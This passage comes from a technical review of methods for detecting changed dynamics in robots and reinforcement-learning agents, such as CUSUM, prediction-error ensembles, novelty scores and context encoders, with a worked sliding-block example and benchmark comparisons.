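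Detection also takes longer when the new law is unknown. In Halme and Koivunen's bound, each unknown parameter adds about $\tfrac12\ln\ln\gamma$ nats to the evidence needed for an alarm. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, that is 1.1 nats, which hardly matters for a single unknown friction coefficient. For a robot with 20 state coordinates that might each shift by an unknown amount, it adds 22 nats to the original 9.2. Halme and Koivunen also describe the window-limited CUSUM, an alternative to GLR that takes less computation. It estimates the shift from a window of recent observations and uses that estimate to score the next observation.

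### Gradual drift

A gradual change supplies little evidence at first. Suppose the friction coefficient falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.20 over 200 steps, as a leak spreads. The shift in the residual grows in proportion to time, so the evidence per step grows with the square of time and the total with the cube. Even a detector that knew the shape of the drift would need about 72 steps to collect 9.2 nats of evidence, compared with 3 steps for a sudden spill. By then the coefficient would be about 0.264. If the leak were ten times slower, detection would take about 330 steps.

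Regular retraining makes slow drift harder to detect. If the designer refits the reference model on recent data as the floor's friction falls, each residual reflects only the drift since the last refit, so the residuals may stay small. This is not a problem if the refitted model tracks the friction closely enough to remain good for planning.

### Change-point detection in reinforcement learning

*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) applies CUSUM to learned neural transition models. Its agent, MBCD, faces a sequence of *contexts*, each with its own dynamics and reward. For each context it has met, the agent keeps a policy and a model, which is a five-network ensemble like PEDM's but also predicts the reward. After each step, it updates one CUSUM per known context, which compares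 that context's model with the current context's model. When one of these sums crosses the threshold, the agent switches to the corresponding model and policy.

MBCD keeps another sum to detect contexts it has never seen. It has no model of such a context, so it uses an imaginary one whose prediction misses the observed outcome by a fixed number of standard deviations, set to 2 in the paper's robot experiments. For the block, this sum changes by $z_t^2/2 - 2$ per step. On the wet floor it gains 1.5 nats per step on average, half of what a detector that knew the new friction would gain. With the 0.2 kg payload at 6 N, it loses about 1.3 nats per step, so MBCD would never treat the payload as new. The sum rises on average only when the shift is larger than about 1.7 standard deviations.

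Alegre and colleagues set the threshold at 100 nats, which gives a false-alarm rate of about $10^{-43}$ per step. At that threshold, the wet floor would take about 67 steps to register as a new context. Yet on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the sums crossed it only a few steps after changes such as a disabled joint. Each step after a change must therefore have added tens of nats, so this is an easy test of detection delay. After training, MBCD nearly matched the cumulative reward of an agent told of each change immediately, even when contexts changed every 25 steps.

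The robot also faced a headwind, which MBCD never distinguished from normal conditions. It used one model for both, apparently with little lasting loss of reward. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind barely changed the transitions. The theoretical guarantees on delay and false alarms assume known distributions, but MBCD has to learn them. To reduce this problem, it starts monitoring a context only after a warm-up period, whose length depends on how much the models in its ensemble disagree.

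Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, instead monitored only the agent's *return*, its total reward over a run. Because the policy changes during learning, they reweight the data from two learning iterations to estimate the return that one common policy would have obtained in each. A statistical test checks whether the two estimates differ, and a running sum (CUSUM) adds 1 when the test finds a difference and subtracts 1 when it doesn't. The method raises an alarm when the sum reaches about three.

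On two simulated tasks, with 50 runs per setting, the detector had no false alarms and no missed changes. Average delays ranged from 3.7 to 4.8 iterations and were longest for the slowest drift on the pendulum task. Each iteration used 100 runs, and each pendulum run had 200 steps, so the delay on that task was 75,000 to 95,000 steps. That may be acceptable during training in simulation, but a robot at work would need a much faster alarm. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that reward signals are often noisy, which can delay detection further.

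Canonaco and colleagues ignore changes that don't affect the return, because they consider them less relevant in practice. That is reasonable if the task stays the same, but not if the next task needs hard pushes that a worn motor can't fully deliver.

Recent work puts more emphasis on choosing actions that reveal changes. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) interrupts normal learning at intervals for a probing episode of random actions. It runs GLR tests on the rewards and transitions from those episodes and restarts the learner when a test detects a change. MASTER, the previous leading method that needed no advance knowledge of the changes, looks for violations of the learner's expected performance. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER would need more than $10^{19}$ episodes before its detector could trigger. In their experiments, which lasted 50,000 episodes,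 DARLING earned more reward than every competitor on ten benchmarks, under both gradual drift and sudden changes. It can't handle infinitely many actions, so the block's continuous force would have to be divided into a few levels.

Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025), in *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels*, address high-dimensional states, where likelihoods are hard to compute. They train a model to estimate how the log-probability of the next state changes as that state varies, then build a CUSUM from these estimates. They prove bounds on false alarms and detection delay.

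Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study faults that the current policy never exposes, such as a weak actuator that the current task doesn't use. Their method chooses short test movements that each exercise one actuator, and compares the robot's response with the one expected from a known fault. Across their simulated robots, it detected 76% of faults, while randomly chosen movements detected 34%, and its average detection delay was about a quarter shorter. It detected 98.5% of faults in the one-legged Hopper but only 16.5% in the Humanoid, where a simpler rule for choosing tests detected 24%.

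## When does changed dynamics show up as novelty?

A wet floor can raise a novelty score in two ways. It can carry the block to speeds or forces that the training log doesn't contain. The changed motion can also be part of the detector's input, if the detector reads more than the current speed and force, such as the next speed or the last ten steps.

### How feedback limits the drift

Under a constant 6 N push, the block's Mahalanobis distance passes the 95% threshold of 2.45 about ten steps after the floor gets wet. Most robots don't push blindly, though. They run in *closed loop*, which means that the controller reacts to the states that its own actions produce. Suppose a *proportional* controller aims for 0.5 m/s and changes the force by 10 N for every m/s of error:

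$$F = 5.88 + 10\,(0.5 - v).$$

The 5.88 N force balances friction on the dry floor. On the wet floor, the same force would add 0.049 m/s per step, but when the block is $x$ m/s too fast, the controller cuts the force by $10x$ N, which takes $0.05 \times 10x/2 = 0.25x$ m/s off the speed in the next step. The two effects cancel at $x = 0.196$, so the block settles near 0.70 m/s, where the force is 3.92 N and equals the friction of the wet floor. That speed is 0.98 standard deviations above its training mean and that force is 2.08 below, so the Mahalanobis distance is 2.3, just under the threshold.

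An *integral* term, which adds up the speed error over time, removes the leftover error. Accumulated speed error is a distance, and if the controller also cuts the force by 20 N for every metre of it, the speed peaks at about 0.64 m/s after six steps and returns to 0.5 m/s after about 30 steps (1.5 seconds). The force settles at 3.92 N with any controller because it has to match the wet floor's friction.

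| Controller on the wet floor | Settled speed | Distance, speed only (threshold 1.96) | Distance, speed and force (threshold 2.45) | Steps above 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, 3 N per m/s | 1.15 m/s | 3.3 | 3.9 | Nearly all |
| Proportional, 10 N per m/s | 0.70 m/s | 1.0 | 2.3 | 33% |
| Proportional, 20 N per m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0.5 | 2.1 | 26% |
| Proportional, 10 N per m/s, plus integral | 0.50 m/s | 0 | 2.1 | 16% |

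The last column is above zero even in rows where the settled distance is below the threshold, because random noise in the speed makes the controller vary the force, and some steps then exceed the threshold. On the dry floor, these controllers almost never exceed it.

Good feedback therefore hides much of the change from a novelty score. A score computed only from the state misses the change entirely, because under integral control the settled speeds have the same distribution on both floors and the AUROC is 0.5. The force is still unusually low, but that has other possible causes. For example, a block that had lost a third of its mass would also settle at 3.92 N on the dry floor.

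How much a novelty score can detect also depends on how the block was pushed when the log was recorded. The log in this example comes from widely varied pushes. If it came from runs of the proportional controller, the logged speeds would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 m/s, and a speed of 0.70 m/s would be 6.5 standard deviations from the mean. The alarm would go off within a few steps of the spill, but it would also go off on the dry floor if an operator raised the target speed to 0.70 m/s.

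Novelty scores should do better on faults that leave a controller less room to compensate. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues found that a state-density score detected a stuck actuator best.

Under feedback control, prediction error still reveals the change if the transition model takes the force as an input, because the standardised residual on the wet floor averages 2.45 at any speed and force. A model that predicts the next speed from the current speed alone, trained on data from the controller's normal operation, detects the change just as well under proportional control, because the speed determines the force. Under integral control, the force also depends on past errors, and this model's residual fades to zero as the force adapts.

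Mittag and colleagues gained little when they gave actions to a detector that scores transitions. The AUROC rose by only 0.010, although alarms came six steps earlier. The gain may have been small because their policies choose each action from the current state, so the states already carry most of the information about the actions. Adding a Mahalanobis score on state-action pairs also brought no discernible benefit.

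### What counts as the input

The total divergence between wet-floor and dry-floor transitions is 3.0 nats in case B. The chain rule can split that total in several ways, depending on which variables one treats as the input.

| Input | What remains to predict | Shift in the input | Shift in the rest, given the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and force | Next speed | 0 | 3.0 nats |
| Speed and next speed | Force | 1.2 nats | 1.8 nats |
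| Speed, force and next speed | Nothing | 3.0 nats | 0 |

The top row is the split this report has used so far, which makes the spill a pure conditional shift. In the bottom row, the same spill is a pure covariate shift. The middle row describes a detector that measures the speed but not the force, so the noise has the larger standard deviation of 0.032 m/s. The input then shifts by $0.049^2/(2 \times 0.032^2)$, or 1.2 nats.

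So a novelty score can detect the wet floor if it reads whole transitions. For the block, the Mahalanobis distance of a whole transition obeys

$$M(s,a,s')^2 = M(s,a)^2 + z^2,$$

where $z$ is the standardised residual. The typical push in case B scored 0 before, and it now scores 2.45 on average noise. With three variables the 95% threshold rises to 2.80, and the score exceeds it on about half of the wet steps. An alarm on the residual alone catches 69%, because it doesn't dilute the evidence with the ordinary variation in speed and force. The sum also mixes the two kinds of mismatch. Case A scores 7.5 with a residual of zero, and a detector that outputs only $M(s,a,s')$ would respond to it in the same way as to a very slippery floor.

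### Windows of recent states

The simplest way for a detector to use more history is to average its score over recent steps. When Mittag and colleagues increased the averaging window of their transition detector from 1 step to 20, its AUROC on medium-severity faults rose by 0.040, four times the overall gain from adding actions. Averaging 20 residuals reduces the noise by a factor of 4.5, so the 0.2 kg payload under a 6 N push shifts the average by about three standard deviations, compared with 0.68 for a single residual.

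Nasvytis and colleagues built a detector, DEXTER, that looks for unusual patterns within a window of the last ten states. For each state coordinate separately, it computes 794 features of the ten values, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An *isolation forest* then scores each coordinate's features. Its random trees split the training data at random thresholds until each point is alone. Unusual points need fewer splits, so fewer splits indicate novelty. DEXTER's final score is the average over all coordinates. It is trained only on normal data and does not use the actions.

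DEXTER did well on the correlated-noise tests that PEDM, the prediction-error detector, mostly failed. On the signal that contained only noise, its AUROC was 0.89 when each value depended on the one before and 0.83 when each depended on the value two steps before. With noise in the observations of three simulated tasks, DEXTER beat all its competitors in 17 of 18 settings. A running sum of its scores, similar to CUSUM and with a threshold that gives a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes, took 20 and 28 steps to raise the alarm on the pure-noise signal. PEDM's scores, accumulated in the same way, didn't trigger an alarm before the episodes ended at 200 steps.

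Severe changes to the physics gave the opposite result. On CartPole, PEDM's sum raised the alarm within 3 steps for all five changes. DEXTER's sum took 50 to 70 steps to raise it for four of them and never raised it for the fifth.

### Do two statistics suffice?

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept DEXTER's isolation forests but replaced the 794 features with two. Their abstract describes these as an episode-wise mean and a similarity to a summary of the training data. In the algorithm itself, both come from the same ten-step window. One is the window's mean. The other measures how close the latest value $x_{10}$ is to the nine before it:

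$$k = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\right),$$

where $s$ and $\sigma$ are settings (here $\sigma$ is not the noise level). Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and 4 for PEDM.

The table averages the AUROCs that the two papers report for the same tests. The noise rows cover 12 settings each on CartPole and the robot arm Reacher, and the physics rows cover five changes each on Reacher.

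| Test | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in the observations | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise acting on the states | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Minor physics changes | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Severe physics changes | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Two statistics, the similarity and the window mean, seem to be enough to detect correlated noise. The similarity depends on time order because it treats the latest value differently from the others. Aljaafari and colleagues nevertheless find the result surprising because they consider neither feature "time-related", and they leave the explanation to future work. If the noise has variance $\tau^2$, the sum in the similarity's exponent averages $18\tau^2$ when the noise is independent from step to step, but only $4\tau^2$ when each value has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before. The spread of the window mean also almost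 triples, because correlated errors no longer cancel.

The claim is much weaker for changed physics. On four of the five severe changes, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99 and DEEDEE between 0.65 and 0.72. When Aljaafari and colleagues removed one feature at a time, the similarity alone scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on every Reacher physics change, so nearly all the detection came from the mean. The mean of ten recent states is a slightly smoothed version of the state, so DEEDEE detects changed physics mostly as an ordinary novelty score does, when the robot reaches unusual states.

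Even that may overstate how well the detectors respond to changed dynamics. On Pusher, another simulated arm, DEEDEE scored 0.84 or 0.85 on all five minor changes and between 0.76 and 0.85 on the severe ones. If it were responding to the change, a 1% change would presumably be harder to detect than one of up to 100%. The scores more likely come from the drift within episodes that Mittag and colleagues found on fault-free runs, because the test compares steps before the change with steps after it. Drift may also explain the results for DEXTER, which scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on all ten minor changes to CartPole and Reacher and usually lower on the severe ones.

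In the DEEDEE paper, Aljaafari and colleagues also write that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with correlated observation noise, but in their own results PEDM scored higher in one of them, 0.87 to 0.82. They list DEXTER's scores for a changed body mass on Reacher as 0.85 and 0.88, but Nasvytis and colleagues reported 0.71 and 0.73. The higher pair is identical to DEXTER's scores for Pusher, so it looks like a copying error, and my table uses the average of Nasvytis and colleagues' figures.

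Once the block has settled under integral control, a larger set of features wouldn't help either detector, because every window of ten speeds has the same distribution on both floors. Each detector can catch the change only in the first 1.5 seconds after the spill. Adding the forces to the window would solve this problem.

### Encoders that infer friction or payload

A transition model can use the window too. A *context encoder* is a network that reads recent states and actions and outputs a few numbers that describe the current conditions. For the block, the calculation doesn't need a network. If the mass is known, each transition gives an estimate of the friction coefficient,

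$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{g}\left(\frac{F}{m} - \frac{\Delta v}{0.05}\right),$$

with an error of about 0.041 due to noise. Averaging 12 transitions brings the error down to 0.012, while the spill changes the coefficient by 0.10. Six steps after the spill, half of the window is still from the dry floor, so the estimate is about 0.25. After 12 steps it is about 0.20.

A model that receives $\hat\mu$ as an input no longer faces a conditional shift, because the same law gives the next speed from the speed, force and friction on both floors. Only the friction value changes. If the training data covered floors this slippery, the model predicts correctly. If not, a novelty score on $\hat\mu$ can flag the new value.

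Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) popularized this idea for walking robots with *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation). They trained a policy in simulation, where an encoder compressed 17 numbers describing conditions such as friction, payload and motor strength into 8 numbers that the policy received. The true conditions aren't available on a real robot, so they trained a second network to estimate the 8 numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second of walking. In simulated tests with changing conditions, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 76.2% when it received the true conditions and 52.1% without the adaptation network.

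They then had a real four-legged robot with plastic-covered feet cross an oily plastic sheet, and it succeeded in 90% of runs. In the one run they plot, two of the estimated numbers changed when the robot began to slip. The gait's rhythm then roughly recovered, with somewhat higher torques, but the two numbers stayed at their new values for as long as the floor was slippery. As with the block under integral control, the behaviour returned almost to normal, but the change was still detectable in the relation between commands and motion.

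The 8 numbers have no fixed meaning, so you can't tell from a shift in them whether friction or payload has changed. Kumar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because different conditions can have the same effect on the robot's motion, as a weak motor and a heavy block do. When they trained a network to estimate the 17 conditions directly, the success rate fell to 56.5%.

Later papers differ on that choice. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) contrasts the two approaches and uses one in between, estimating the total outside force on the robot without reconstructing the payload. *SplitAdapter* (2026), for humanoid robots that carry boxes, uses one branch to estimate the mass of the load and another to encode changes in the robot itself. *DexFormer* (2026) trains a single policy on the history of many different robot hands, with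 no separate encoder, so it produces no estimate that could be monitored.

In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) estimated the robot's joint limits and the extra mass on its trunk. In simulation, policies using either physical or compressed estimates performed almost as well as one given the true values. Direct estimation may have worked better for them than for Kumar and colleagues because they had only two kinds of change to tell apart. They chose physical estimates for the real robot because people can inspect them.

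The encoder reads a window of 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, and its estimates converged within about that time after a sudden change. A window of about 50 steps gave the most accurate estimates but a slower response. On the real robot with a 5 kg payload, the adaptive policy succeeded in five of ten trials and the policy without adaptation in none. That is a clear gain, but it falls short of the stable walking under that load described in the paper's abstract.

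An encoder can also help with conditions outside its training range if the model that uses it has the right structure. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics*, built a model of a robot arm in which the context changes only the arm's inertia and potential energy, and the equations of motion determine the rest. They trained it on payloads of 0.1 to 2 kg and tested it while the payload grew from 0.1 to 4 kg. The table shows the error in the carried cube's predicted position 0.3 seconds ahead.

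| Model | Payload up to 2 kg | Payload of 2–4 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Context and equations of motion | 4.9 cm | 6.8 cm |
| Context only (CaDM) | 6.1 cm | 11.4 cm |
| Equations of motion only (DeLaN) | 7.0 cm | 25.8 cm |

The model without a context can't detect that the payload has changed, and its error nearly quadruples. In these simulated results, even the best model misses by about the width of the cube, 4.8 cm. Lee and colleagues trained their model with the true payloads as labels, which CaDM and DeLaN did not receive in this comparison.

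An encoder describes the dynamics it encounters in terms of the conditions it was trained on. Suppose its training data cover the block with different payloads, but only on the dry floor. On the wet floor under a steady 6 N push, the block gains 0.052 m/s per step, as a 1.5 kg block would on the dry floor. The encoder therefore infers a mass of 1.5 kg, and the model's predictions are right as long as the force stays at 6 N. At 8 N they are off by 0.016 m/s per step.

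### Ensembles that read the outcomes

Ensemble disagreement can respond to changed dynamics when the ensemble's input contains their effects. In *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data*, Anteneh (2026) simulated a laser-driven, atom-like system that emits photons at random times. Ten networks learned to estimate the laser's *detuning*, the gap between the system's natural frequency and the laser's, from the delays between 48 photons. All the training data had the same *Rabi frequency*, which measures how strongly the laser drives the system. As Anteneh moved the Rabi frequency further from its training value, the ensemble's uncertainty almost always rose, and disagreement among the networks was the component most likely to rise.

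This is consistent with the finding that disagreement misses the wet floor. A transition model's input is the situation before the outcome, whereas these networks' inputs, the photon delays, are outcomes of the dynamics. A new Rabi frequency changes the distribution of the delays, a covariate shift for the networks. It also changes which detuning a given record of delays implies, so the networks' estimates can be wrong as well as uncertain.

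But the disagreement may not rise if the changed system produces records like those from a different detuning in training, because the networks can then agree on the wrong value. On the wet floor, for example, an ensemble of encoders trained only on different payloads could agree that the block's mass is 1.5 kg.

De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation*, found a similar rise for a simulated spacecraft. Five networks predicted gyroscope corrections from one-second windows of sensor data, and their disagreement grew steadily as the researchers added noise, drift and signal loss to the sensors. The spacecraft's dynamics stayed the same, however. It is unclear how unfamiliar the faults were, because the researchers write in one place that they kept the faulty data out of training and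 in another that they retrained the ensembles with it.

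## What do comparative tests show?

Tests that run many detectors on the same faults mostly match the sliding block example. Prediction error usually does best when the dynamics change, while density scores and ensemble disagreement stay near chance unless the change also makes the inputs unfamiliar. The size of the measured gap depends on which normal steps the testers use for comparison. Published benchmarks barely cover the opposite case, in which an agent reaches novel states under unchanged dynamics.

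### Sensor faults and dynamics changes

In 2021, Danesh and Fern built a benchmark from seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and walking on four legs (Ant). For each task they recorded 10,000 normal runs, plus 1,000 runs per fault, with the fault starting at a random step. Four faults corrupt the sensors: random noise, readings stuck at zero, a calibration error that multiplies the reading, and slow drift. The other four change the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, different gravity, and altered body parts such as a longer pole or a weaker engine. They kept the faults mild enough that the policy didn't fail at once, because a crash is trivial to detect.

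All four of their detectors, including RIQN, predict the next observation from earlier ones and score the error. On Ant, the AUROC averaged over the four detectors was 0.96 for sensor faults and 0.77 for dynamics changes. Dynamics changes were harder to detect on every task, with AUROC lower by 0.12 to 0.19, even though they reduced reward more. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the reward was 2,678 in normal runs, about 1,900 with sensor faults and about 1,540 with changed dynamics.

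One likely reason is that none of the four detectors takes the action as input. If we leave the force out of the block's model, the AUROC for detecting the wet floor falls from 0.92 to 0.76. For sensor drift, the remedy was to predict further ahead. RIQN detected drift much better when it predicted 10 or 20 steps ahead, while most other sensor faults were easiest to detect one step ahead.

Danesh and Fern used CUSUM, which keeps a running sum, to turn the scores into alarms. Average false-alarm rates on the seven tasks ranged from 9% to 18% of normal steps, which they consider far too high for practical use. Rates that high also make the detection delays hard to interpret. On CartPole, where the false-alarm rate was 18%, the alarm came 6 to 7 steps after the fault on average. An alarm that went off at random on 18% of steps would take 5.6 steps on average. False alarms from a running sum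 probably come in clusters, so one would take longer than that to occur by chance, but chance may still explain much of the short delay.

### Scores that rise in clean runs

Danesh and Fern computed the AUROC within each run, counting the steps before the fault as normal and the steps after it as anomalous. Aljaafari and colleagues labelled their runs the same way when they tested DEEDEE, following Nasvytis and colleagues. This method inflates the AUROC if a detector's scores would have risen during the run even without the fault.

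Suppose that every run of the block starts on smooth floor and ends on worn tiles, where the noise is twice as large. The runs in the training log did the same, so nothing has changed. But if we label the steps on the tiles as anomalous, the size of the residual detects them with an AUROC of 0.70.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues solve this by pairing every faulty run with a fault-free run that has the same random seed. They compare each score after the fault begins with the paired run's score at the same time step. In the block example, both runs would then be on the worn tiles, and a fault with no effect would get an AUROC of 0.5.

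To see how much the old method inflates results, the researchers labelled the last two thirds of clean LunarLander runs as anomalous. A detector that measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate (*Lyapunov divergence*) scored 0.81 on these runs, although they contained no anomalies. PEDM, ensemble disagreement and the Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.64 and 0.68. Kernel density scored 0.38, because its anomaly scores tended to fall during a run. When the researchers switched to clean twins, the divergence detector's average over nine real faults dropped from 0.90 to 0.54, and PEDM's from 0.94 to 0.87.

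In a follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues found the same artefact in eight of 15 detectors. The artefact can distort comparisons between detectors as well as their individual scores. In a pilot with a single policy and no clean twins, giving a detector the actions seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09, but with clean twins and ten policies per task, the gain was 0.010.

The artefact probably didn't cause PEDM's earlier successes. If PEDM's scores had been rising by themselves on those tasks, even a negligible change would have looked detectable, but PEDM stayed near chance on Haider and colleagues' 1% changes.

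A faulty run and its clean twin drift apart after the fault, so the clean lander may already be on the ground while the faulty one is still in the air. The difference in their scores then reflects everything that followed from the fault, including any novel states. Mittag and colleagues include these consequences deliberately, but a density score can therefore do well on a dynamics fault by responding to the novel states rather than to the changed dynamics.

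### Nine faults on one lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* tests eight detectors on LunarLander with one trained policy, 30 clean runs for fitting and 20 runs per fault. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault begins at step 166. PEDM had the highest average AUROC over the nine faults (0.87). Kernel density averaged 0.73, ensemble disagreement 0.72 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.65.

A detector that summarises recent observations with simple statistics, such as their means and spreads, scored at least 0.998 on the three easy faults, which were random noise, readings that drop to zero and readings shuffled in time. The table shows the best detector for each of the other six faults.

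| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay of its alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded states shift and spread out (*regime switch*) | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 steps |
| Engine command sticks | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 steps |
| Every change of state is scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 steps |
| The scaling grows over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 steps |
| Observations arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 steps |
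| Scaling only while the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 steps |

Mittag and colleagues warn against concluding that a density score can identify a stuck engine. A stuck engine soon puts the lander into unusual states, and the density score responds to those states.

PEDM rarely raised an alarm in time for the faults on which it ranked first by AUROC. The delays in the last column show this, since a run without an alarm counts as 334 steps, the most that can remain after the fault begins. The cause is PEDM's threshold, which an operator has to pick but the AUROC doesn't depend on. It was set to the highest score in the held-out clean data, which had also made PEDM insensitive on HalfCheetah. The detector based on recent statistics had an AUROC of 0.899 on scaled changes, almost the same as PEDM's, and raised the alarm after 27 steps.

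### Fifteen detectors on six tasks

The follow-up study covers LunarLander, Acrobot (a two-link pendulum), three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a miniature version of the video game Breakout. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies for each task and repeated the procedure for each policy, so their error bars reflect differences between policies. Before running any detector, they set the severity of each fault using only its measured effect on the runs, so they could not choose severities that favoured a particular method.

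Of the 54 combinations of fault and task, 15 failed this check, for example because a more severe setting had less effect or made the simulator unstable. Only four faults passed on all six tasks: random noise, readings that drop to zero, the regime switch and the stuck actuator. The first three alter the recorded observations after a clean run, and only the stuck actuator changes what happens in the simulator. The averages in the next table therefore mostly measure how well the detectors find sensor faults, even though many of them model the dynamics.

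| Detector | AUROC on the four common faults | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 11.1 steps |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 12.5 steps |
| Residual of a single model | 0.911 | 11.8 steps |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 46.4 steps |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 27.1 steps |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 53.1 steps |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 47.2 steps |

*ACTI* (Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility) is the detector that the study introduces. It trains a forward model, $q_f$, to predict the next state from the current one, and a reverse model, $q_r$, to work out the current state from the next one. Both receive the commanded action. The raw score is the difference between their log-likelihoods,

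$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

The idea was that some normal transitions are hard to predict in both directions, so the difficulty should cancel in the difference. ACTI then measures how far $i_t$ lies from its average at that time step in clean runs, divides that distance by the usual spread at that step, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

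The reverse model did not improve detection. A version with only the forward model had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised its alarms 2.2 steps earlier, and Mittag and colleagues recommend that version. They suggest that the two models make correlated errors. The block is an extreme example, because its change of speed depends on the force and hardly at all on which of the two speeds the model receives. The forward and reverse residuals are therefore nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, so subtracting one log-likelihood from the other cancels the evidence of a change along with the difficulty of the prediction. When the floor gets wet at the block's typical speed, the forward log-likelihood drops by 3.0 nats on average, but the difference changes by less than 0.1.

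So ACTI's lead over PEDM must come from something else, most likely the averaging. On faults of medium severity, lengthening the window from 1 to 20 steps raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but increased the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. That gain in AUROC is about as large as ACTI's margin over PEDM, which scores each step by itself. PEDM might do as well with the same averaging, but the study didn't test this. The margin was widest for the weakest faults, where ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM 0.827, as one would expect if averaging explained the lead.

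The delays are easier to compare here than in *OOD-RL-Bench*, because every detector in the table raises an alarm on about 5% of clean steps. But a random alarm at that rate would take 20 steps on average, so even the best delays, around 12 steps, partly reflect luck. Disagreement and the Mahalanobis distance took longer than a random alarm would. Their scores probably change slowly, so false alarms come in bunches with long gaps between them. A run without an alarm also counts as a delay of all the remaining steps, at least 333, so a few missed faults can greatly raise an average.

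Computation time also rules out some detectors. ACTI scored a transition in 1.7 microseconds and PEDM in 222 microseconds (medians over the six tasks). DEXTER took 18 milliseconds, and 117 milliseconds on Breakout, which is longer than the block's 50-millisecond step.

### When the dynamics change

The relevant fault for changed dynamics multiplies every change of state by a constant factor. It passed the severity check on only three tasks, because strong scaling made the simulations of the three walking robots numerically unstable. The table gives the AUROC averaged over five severities and ten policies.

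| Detector | Acrobot | LunarLander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.537 | 0.545 | 0.835 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.587 | 0.536 | 0.843 |
| Residual of a single model | 0.868 | 0.686 | 0.833 |
| PEDM | 0.948 | 0.790 | 0.727 |

The results on Acrobot and LunarLander fit the theory. The Mahalanobis distance and disagreement perform close to chance there, although both did well on the four common faults, most of which corrupt the observations and so give the detectors unfamiliar inputs. The residual and PEDM, which use the real next state, do much better. The gaps are far larger than the differences between policies (PEDM's 95% interval on Acrobot is 0.942 to 0.953). When the scale factor grows gradually, the detectors rank in nearly the same order on both tasks, but the residual and PEDM have lower AUROCs.

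Disagreement and the single-model residual are especially useful to compare because both use networks that predict the next state from the state and action, but only the residual checks the prediction against the observed next state. On Acrobot, that check adds about 0.28 to AUROC. Haider and colleagues had seen a similar drop on CartPole when they removed the check from PEDM.

LunarLander may be harder than Acrobot because the lander's state often changes little from one step to the next, so the change stays small even after scaling. PEDM's score also varied with severity. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, it was 0.608 when the state changes were 15% larger than normal and 0.927 when they were 2.2 times as large. The average over the five severities in that sweep is 0.79, the same as PEDM's average in the follow-up.

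The order reverses on Breakout, where PEDM has the lowest score and all the others are between 0.83 and 0.85. The novelty scores are probably high because the fault doesn't act on the game's physics. Breakout's observation is about 1,600 black-or-white pixels, which Mittag and colleagues compress into 128 numbers with a fixed random projection. They describe the faults on this task as feedback at the level of observations, whereas the faults on the simulated robots change the physical state. If the fault multiplies the change between two compressed screens, the result usually matches no screen that the game can show, so the detector receives an input unlike anything in training. Novelty scores and disagreement both respond to such inputs.

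PEDM's weakness needs a separate explanation. It also did worst on Breakout for the four common faults, with an AUROC of 0.805 against at least 0.885 on every other task. When a brick vanishes or a ball bounces, many of the 128 numbers jump at once, and PEDM's normal distributions describe such jumps badly. Its random samples also add noise in all 128 directions, which could hide a moderate error that is still visible in the single model's residual. The study doesn't test either explanation.

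Scaling every change of state only roughly imitates a wet floor or a payload. A block under a 6 N push gains 0.003 m/s per step on the dry floor and 0.049 on the wet floor, but doubling the dry-floor change gives only 0.006. The scaling also applies to positions, so a lander with doubled changes moves twice as far in a step as its velocity allows, which no payload or slippery surface can cause. This contradiction should be easy to detect with a learned transition model, so the AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.95 may be too optimistic for real changes in friction.

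### Novel states under unchanged dynamics

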